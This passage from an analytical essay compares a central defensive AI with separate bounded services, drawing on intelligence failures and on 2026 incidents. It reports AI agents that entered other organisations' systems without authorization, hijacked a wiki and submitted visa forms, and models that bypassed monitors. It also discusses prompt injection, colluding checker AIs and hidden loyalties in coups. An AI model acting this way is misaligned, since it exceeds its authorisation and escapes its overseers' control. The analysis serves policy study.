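Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. An agency that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get answers that are less independent than it expects. Some of the agreement probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models.

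Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If these correlations held for the analysts in the earlier pooling formula, three models would catch about 65 percent of plots, compared with 60 percent for one model. Three people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would catch about 83 percent.

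That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If two forecasters both say 30 percent and the event happens, both are off by 70 points, even if 30 percent was a sensible estimate. Errors measured this way will correlate among any good forecasters, and the human range comes from different questions. The models were also older and less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, and they all worked from the same short description of each question.

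More recent studies still find a lot of shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model were equivalent to little more than one.

Even the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them attempted (5.2 percent), while a calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, but the low end is still above the prediction. An office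 that consulted all 67 models on one of those 17 problems would have had no correct answer to choose from.

In other cases one model has the right answer and the rest outvote it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right. But the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Similarly, the Energy Department's engineers were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes in 2002, but most of the other agencies were wrong.

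Combining models works better when they differ. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) recounts that an earlier group of 12 models did about as well as 925 human forecasters on 31 questions. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions to look for the best mix of five forecasts from a pool of five models, and the best mix used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues work for Mantic and did not calculate margins of error, so the order is more reliable than the exact figures.

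An office can also change how many models must agree before it raises an alarm. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no screening tests. Setting the threshold according to how harmful each kind of error is, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the total loss by about 16 percent. The reduction was still about 13 percent when they treated the models' errors as independent. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which an agency has to do for itself.

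### One model in many offices

If a fusion center, NCTC and the FBI all used the same model to rate tips, a tip that it underrated would get the same low rating three times, and each office would take the others' agreement as support. With Curveball, the agencies shared a source without knowing how much depended on him. Offices that shared a model could make the same mistake even if their sources were independent.

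In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, the share would have been about 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). Some of the 20 percent deserved to be rejected everywhere, so not all of the difference is error. But if twenty offices screened tips this way, nobody would look again at the tips all twenty had passed over.

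Shared models also help an enemy. Someone who wants to plant a false report can test drafts on a commercial model, and a draft that fools it may fool every office that uses the same model.

Analysts could preserve some independence by forming their own views before seeing the model's. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and found none, although the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Those forecasters were also unusually skilled, and an analyst with 300 reports waiting may be more inclined to accept the model's rating.

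### Assigning a case and acting on it

AI can suggest which threat is most urgent and how to respond. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), three security analysts accepted or rejected language models' work on tasks that included ranking threats and proposing responses. They accepted work from the stronger general models more often, but the study concluded that human oversight was still essential. Acceptance by three analysts is also a weaker test of the advice than whether it worked.

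Even a good suggestion from AI does not make anyone responsible for acting on it. AI might have recommended a lead agency for the Southport attacker, for example, but the agencies could still have passed his case on.

Once a defender has authority, AI can help it act quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the July attack two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face controlled its own systems, so it did not need anyone's permission to act. But it had no control over the source of the attack, which was at OpenAI.

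### Who knew what in 2026

In each of the 2026 incidents, AI agents or models belonging to one organization used or entered another's systems without authorization. Companies and governments held different parts of the evidence, much as the CIA and the FBI had in the Kuala Lumpur case.

| Incident | Began | Outsiders learned of the company's role | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
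| OpenAI's agent and Australian Medicare files | June 18 | September 10 | 84 days |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's model and a State Department visa form | May | October 8 | About 5 months |

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the effects, but did not identify the relevant activity in its own network until July 19. It connected that activity to the intrusion on July 20 and announced the link the next day.

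Shared data would have helped here. If OpenAI had received the stolen credentials on July 16 and searched its own records for them, it might have found the link four days sooner. If it had made that comparison only after its own investigation began, it would have saved about a day. A duty to report would have done little, because Hugging Face had come forward without one and OpenAI could not report what it did not know. A central defender that could see both companies' records might have found the link before July 16, but it would have needed constant access to OpenAI's internal tests and Hugging Face's systems.

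Other AI companies also lacked information. Fortune (2026) reported that executives were publicly demanding more details from OpenAI, which had promised a technical report without giving a date. Anyone training similar agents had good reason to want to know what had gone wrong.

In the Australian case, a duty to report would have made more difference. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal on June 18. OpenAI found out in August, during its review after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on September 10 in an email to a public mailbox. A strict deadline would have shortened the delay by 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. The other 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI knew, and only an earlier search of its records or an alarm at the portal would have shortened that period. A central defender would have needed to watch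 an Australian government website and an American company's computers, with permission from both countries.

The email to a public mailbox suggests that nobody had decided whom OpenAI should tell. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the delay and the method, though he later called the privacy consequences minor. OpenAI's Chris Lehane admitted that the company should have been much faster.

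Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models were responsible for breaches dating back to April. The value of a duty to report depends on when the company found out. If it learned of the breaches only in July, most of the delay came before it knew, and better monitoring of its own tests would have helped more than a reporting rule.

In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, dates the notice to October 8. The department had the forms but apparently didn't know that an AI had sent them. Anthropic had that information, so combining more government files would not have explained the applications.

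Much of the delay over the Medicare files, and possibly over Anthropic's breaches, came before the company knew what its own AI had done. This resembles the 9/11 Commission's complaint that the FBI did not know what information it already had. Software that searches a company's own records might shorten that part of the delay, but connecting companies to governments will not.

### Reporting channels since the attack

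Existing rules covered the Hugging Face attack poorly. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. In January 2025, the Trump administration had cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cybersecurity threats, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

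OpenAI set up its own reporting system on September 16. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes how any employee can flag a case, which investigators then put on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require telling someone outside the company, have no deadline, even though a delay in these cases is the most likely to hurt someone else.

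Whoever defines an incident also decides what outsiders hear. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident, so a legal duty to report security incidents might not have led the company to disclose it.

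A broader definition can produce too many reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, most of them during tests and with no known harm. A government that received every one would soon be in the same position as the DHS reviewers who sorted fusion center reports. When Singapore asked AI companies in October to share details of incidents immediately, Lehane described the same choice, saying that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. OpenAI promised to alert Singapore once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline.

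Australia went further after the Medicare case. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, its government promised a new AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. These include considering mandatory notification within set times, so the government has not yet committed to a deadline.

In Washington the job went to the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the DNI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. After Anthropic's visa disclosure, the force called reporting and fixing incidents a national security obligation but mentioned no penalty for companies that failed to do so. The force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a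 senior defense official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

On October 16, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as a significant, uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls. They also define near misses, which could allow companies to learn from a failure before it hurts anyone. But if an enemy used prompt injection to make an agent misbehave, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so a report limited to control incidents might omit it. Security staff would have to catch that case under the ordinary rules for cyberattacks.

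The force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent. Limiting liability addresses the kind of lopsided penalty that the 9/11 Commission criticized in the intelligence agencies, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to wait to report until it is certain.

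In December the force met the AI companies to discuss an accord on internal controls that they had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says that the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that an independent committee overseeing their control teams was to meet by January 31, 2027. Auditors could help a company learn sooner what its agents have done, if they examine the agents' activity as well as the company's written policies.

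## One central defensive AI or several separate services

The evidence about the 2026 AI incidents was scattered across companies and countries, and no office was entitled to see all of it. One answer would be a central defensive AI with access to all the evidence. The other would be to keep the defenders separate, with each running its own bounded services.

### The case for a single defender

Attackers ignore the boundaries that defenders have to respect. Frank Cilluffo, who directs a security institute at Auburn University, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that America's adversaries "organize around our vulnerabilities" rather than around its bureaucracies. According to the committee's review, Chinese hackers got into American critical infrastructure and the government did not notice for years, and Russian intelligence hacked SolarWinds, a software supplier, and nobody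 noticed for a year. When hackers come in through a supplier, each customer sees only a small part of the intrusion, much as the CIA and the NSA each saw part of the meeting in Kuala Lumpur.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. In his main example, almost anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people, a few will always want to cause mass destruction, and ordinary police could not stop all of them in time.

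Bostrom considers four responses. Governments could hold back the dangerous technology, reduce the number of people who would misuse it, police people before they act, or create a world authority strong enough to restrain states. To show how far preventive policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers, who can speak to the wearer or send the police.

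In that scheme AI does the surveillance and people decide how to respond, so it falls short of a central defensive AI. Bostrom does not claim that his hypothesis is true or that the surveillance would be worth having overall, and he warns that a tyrant could use it.

Under total surveillance, missed attackers would probably be a harder problem than false alarms, as some invented figures illustrate. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, a world of eight billion would produce 800,000 false alarms daily. At ten minutes each, about 17,000 officers could handle them, which is a small police force for the whole world. But if 100 people tried to use the weapon over the years and the system had a 99 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The argument for total surveillance depends on a system that almost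 never misses, and no warning system in this history has come close.

Later proposals mostly concern who should build advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States government would take over the leading AI work by 2027 or 2028 because private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed that only an international consortium, MAGIC, be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, while everyone else could still build narrow systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a national crash program because rivals who feared American dominance would have reason to sabotage it. A country could centralize AI development and still divide its national defense among many agencies, or do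 the reverse.

Speed is the best argument for letting an AI act as well as watch. An attack run by software may be over before the officials responsible have agreed on who is in charge. How sure a defender should be before acting depends on the costs:

act when p > c / (c + h)

A defender should act when p > c/(c + h), where p is the probability that the threat is real, c is the cost of acting against something harmless, and h is the harm that acting in time would prevent. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 million. If disconnecting a server for an hour costs $10,000, the defender should do it whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1 percent. If the only available response is to shut down a regional power grid at a cost of $5 million, the defender should do it only when the chance exceeds about 33 percent.

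The formula supports automatic action when the action does little harm and is easy to undo. The organization that owns the server can take such action itself, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The formula gives much less support to automatic arrests or airstrikes. The cost c also includes lost credibility, which Israel's chief of staff experienced after his false alarm in May 1973.

Centralizing helps most when an attacker can choose the weakest of many defenders. If a hacker tries 100 hospitals and each has a 95 percent chance of keeping him out, the chance that all 100 do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. A shared service that raised each hospital's chance to 99.9 percent would increase the chance of keeping him out of all 100 to about 90 percent.

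Separate services can do better than one central AI when an attacker has to get past each of them in turn. If five independent checks each catch 60 percent of plotters, only about 1 percent get past all five, while a single central check that catches 95 percent lets through 5 percent. Khalid al-Mihdhar had to pass a visa office, a border inspector and an airport checkpoint. Merging them into one check would have removed two chances to stop him, although three checks that all rely on the same watchlist are hardly independent.

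### The case for bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could arrive as a growing collection of services rather than as one agent with its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, and together they could do nearly everything people wanted from a single agent.

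Drexler thought societies could use such services to build defenses strong enough to contain a hostile superintelligent agent. This depends on building the defenses before the agent appears. He also thought designers could keep AI systems assigned to check one another from colluding, partly by making the systems differ in what they know and do. Real differences are harder to get than he may have expected, because accurate models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

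AI companies have not limited themselves to bounded services, as the agents behind the 2026 incidents show. A government that wanted bounded services for its defenses would have to require this when buying them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for developing technologies that favor defense without giving a central authority more power. His examples include air filtration, vaccines and more secure software. Many of these protect people without anyone identifying the attacker. An air filter removes a virus regardless of who released it, so it avoids the base-rate problem that watchlists have.

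Reinforced cockpit doors, which airlines installed after September 11, work the same way. They would have obstructed all four teams of hijackers even if no one had known any of their names. But a barrier that keeps strangers out also protects an insider who means harm. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

Buterin accepted one kind of central power. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if milder measures such as liability rules proved inadequate, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. The approvals would cover every machine or none, so the scheme would integrate authority without letting anyone shut down a rival and carry on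 alone. It would not stop attacks that don't rely on these machines, such as a terrorist's homemade bomb.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the danger from whoever controls a defensive AI. They point out that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse, and that AI could replace those people. They describe three ways this could help a small group: AI workers loyal only to a leader, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Their remedies include AI that refuses to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing capabilities among several independent bodies.

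The Soviet KGB was something like a central defender with human staff. It ran foreign intelligence, domestic security and the border guards, and in August 1991 its chairman helped lead a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because officers in the KGB's own special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An AI defender would have to be designed to refuse such an order, and the people who might give the order could also have a say in the design. But *AI-Enabled Coups* is about power seized from within, so it offers little guidance on which arrangement best stops outside attackers.

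### What Washington has set up so far

The House Intelligence Committee made 20 recommendations in its August 2026 review, and none would give an AI system power to act. The most relevant is for the intelligence agencies to build compatible platforms, using AI from "trusted vendors", so they could share intelligence and signs of threats in real time while keeping their security controls. This would integrate the agencies' data, and the plural "vendors" leaves room for more than one supplier.

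Another recommendation is to examine whether AI could help reduce overclassification, a cause of stovepiping. If fewer reports were classified unnecessarily, a sheriff without a clearance could read more of them.

The committee wanted the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster for collection, analysis and warning, with rigorous testing, human oversight and strong privacy protections. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* (2026) estimated that a tenth of the review concerned AI and complained that it contained no specific measure to prevent an AI disaster. The complaint is fair about terrorists' use of AI, which the members only urged officials to "carefully consider" how to prevent. The proposals for the agencies' own systems are more concrete.

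To detect foreign campaigns made up of many small hostile acts, the committee wants analysts to look for patterns and require less proof of a foreign government's intentions. This proposal is not among the numbered recommendations, but it could matter more than any of them. A lower standard of proof would produce extra alarms, which seem acceptable if each one leads someone to look again at a suspicious investment. But the 2002 estimate on Iraq shows the danger of a low standard when the response may be war.

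The Super Intelligence Force has a narrower mandate than its name suggests. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order making "super intelligence" the executive branch's term for AI places no obligations on companies. President Trump's October 4 announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), directs the force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its contacts with companies, the public and operators of critical infrastructure. Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, leads it alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

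The force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it will also consider how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under their existing authorities. Clayton is responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, but planning does not include the power to carry out the plans. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the force as concentrating on current law to get companies to behave responsibly. So if the force wants to compel a company to do something, one of its members will probably have to use the powers of his regular job.

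Other departments have kept their own powers. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department set up a separate task force to organize its AI cases and act as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors are supposed to notify that task force about AI cases when it asks. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programs will continue as before.

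The government has centralized mainly by giving more work to one man, Jay Clayton. As director of national intelligence, he already oversees the intelligence agencies, which had wanted a greater role in evaluating advanced AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. In November he also became head of the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a successor, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026), which cites Axios.

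Clayton has three jobs for now, the same number the 9/11 Commission thought was too many for the director of central intelligence. The arrangement makes him responsible for cyber incidents, foreign intelligence and AI policy, which might help him see connections between them. But if he dismisses a warning in one job, he is unlikely to reconsider it in another. None of these announcements gives the force its own database or AI system, so it is still far from being a central defensive AI.

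### Four designs and six failures

Four designs cover most of the choices. Separate agencies each keep their own records, assess them and act independently. Agencies with shared files can search one another's records but still write separate assessments. A central analyst reads everything and issues one assessment, and the agencies decide what to do about it. A central defender issues the assessment and also acts on it. People, AI or a mixture could fill any of these roles.

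| Case | Separate agencies | Shared files | Central analyst | Central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | Leaves the FBI unaware of Mihdhar and Hazmi | Gives the FBI their names and visas in 2000, if someone reads them | Could link Mihdhar to the Cole attack, but the FBI still has to search | Could order the search and alert airlines, if it rates the men as dangerous |
| Iraq's weapons | Preserves the dissent on the tubes, hides the doubts about Curveball | Reveals the doubts and preserves the dissent | Reveals the doubts, but a wrong assessment has no rival | Same risk, and an error could lead straight to action |
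| Christmas 2009 | The father's warning might stay at the State Department | Largely in place, and failed | Good chance of joining the warning to the partial reports | Could also cancel the visa, and those of many innocent people |
| 2010 leak | Limits the loss to one agency's records | Enlarges it | Needs fewer human readers, but one break-in exposes everything | Same exposure, and an intruder might direct its actions |
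| January 6 | Fewer warnings reach the Capitol Police | Little change | Supplies the missing overall assessment | Could order protection, but only if its superiors allow it |
| October 7 | Little change | Little change, unless one agency doubts the shared belief | Worse if it holds that belief, better if it does not | Could put the whole border on alert, or decide there is no need |

These entries are guesses about how events might have gone, and several depend on how good the judge is, since a brilliant central analyst would beat three mediocre ones. The table is more useful for showing what a mistake would do in each design.

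A central analyst helps most where somebody had the right clue and did not pursue it. It might have read the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and in 2009 it might have matched a father's warning to reports that partly identified his son. But much of this improvement does not require a single analyst to interpret the evidence. A service limited to finding matches could search every agency's files and alert each office concerned, leaving several offices to decide what the match means.

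Judges who share files are not necessarily independent, though. According to the House Intelligence Committee, more than 60 percent of the articles in the president's daily brief draw at least partly on a single program, which collects foreigners' communications from American service providers. An enemy who learned to plant false messages among those communications could influence much of what the president reads, even if many analysts had checked it.

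The difference between advising and acting matters most when the system is unsure. In the hypothetical search for one plotter among 500,000 people, two independent clues still left about 560 innocent people under suspicion. A central analyst would give investigators the names to check. A central defender that canceled visas on that evidence would stop the plotter at once but also wrongly punish about 560 others. The defender could instead order extra airport searches, which would be much easier to justify.

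In both the Iraq and October 7 cases, it mattered what happened to people who disagreed. The Energy Department's engineers could record their view of the aluminum tubes because they had an institution of their own. The Israeli analyst who took Hamas's plan seriously could at least put her objections to a colonel. A central analyst could publish its doubts and the best contrary reading of the evidence, and an AI could do this for every assessment with little effort. It is less clear whether anyone would act on a dissent written by the same system that wrote the main conclusion.

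A central defender run by the executive branch would have answered to the president on January 6, however good its judgment, and Congress was meeting that day to certify his defeat. The Capitol Police report to Congress partly so that the president cannot command them. That separation left nobody in charge. Giving a presidential defender power over the Capitol might have brought more officers, but it might also have let the president decide whether they came.

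A central system could help prevent leaks, an advantage that Davidson and his co-authors' argument does not cover. If an AI had searched the State Department's cables on behalf of SIPRNet's users and reported only relevant matches, far fewer people would have needed to open the documents. The risk would then lie with the system and the technicians who maintained it, and outsiders would have a new way to interfere, through prompt injection.

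### Human limits and an untested machine

Supporters of a central AI can reasonably reply that most of these failures happened because people changed jobs or assumed that someone else was handling the case. An AI could read every cable, keep every case open and ignore the career incentives that made agents reluctant to share. It would not need to protect its budget from a rival agency, unless its makers trained it to care about that.

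An AI would also be easier to test for stubborn beliefs. The House committee recommended that agencies study their correct judgments as well as their failures, and ask how they would interpret the same reports about a different country. A human analyst would remember the original file, but an agency could give thousands of altered files to fresh copies of a model and measure how often changing only the country's name changed the answer.

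But testing people in the same way would not have exposed every human weakness behind these failures, and AI has weaknesses of its own. Several copies of an AI may all miss the same thing, even when they argue with each other. Freedom from boredom and rivalry would not have helped much with Curveball, whose reports looked sound to anyone who did not know about the doubts about him. The 2026 incidents are also a reason for caution about giving agents broad authority, although most of them involved systems under test rather than systems designed for defense.

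No defender in the American record has had full authority. Congress barred NCTC from directing operations, so we can't tell from its failures whether a stronger center would have succeeded. The people who want to build one have to show that it would be safe.

There has been one large technical experiment in central defense, though it covered only computers. The security company CrowdStrike runs software with deep access to its customers' machines, which lets it respond to new attacks everywhere at once. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Customers had presumably bought the service because it stopped attacks that they could not stop alone. Both the damage from the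 outage and the protection from attacks are relevant to a central defensive AI, but prevented attacks are much harder to count than crashed machines.

Testing could reduce the uncertainty about wrongful actions more easily than the uncertainty about missed plots. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Harmless cases are plentiful, so an agency could test the system on 30,000 of them and, if it wrongly acted on none, conclude that it does so in fewer than about one in 10,000. Real plots are rare, and showing that the system misses fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 plots without a miss, or 30 years at ten plots a year. Testing on simulated plots would be quicker, but an enemy would try something the simulations left out.

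Bounded services are easier to test, because a service that matches names handles thousands of checkable cases every day. Their weakness is that nobody may be responsible for the overall result. One service matches a name, another ranks the threat, a third drafts a request to the police, and each works as designed while the case waits for a person to take it up. Something like this happened among human agencies in the case of the Southport attacker. If designers remove the wait by letting each service trigger the next automatically, the chain may behave like a single agent with authority to act, even though nobody decided to build one or tested the whole chain.

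Drexler's and Buterin's proposals also work only while defense is possible. If Bostrom's black ball let one person destroy a city with common materials, five checks that each caught 60 percent of plotters would be far too weak. A government might then accept dangers from a central defender that would be unreasonable to accept today. But the government would have to build the system before the weapon spread, when it could not yet know whether the weapon was possible.
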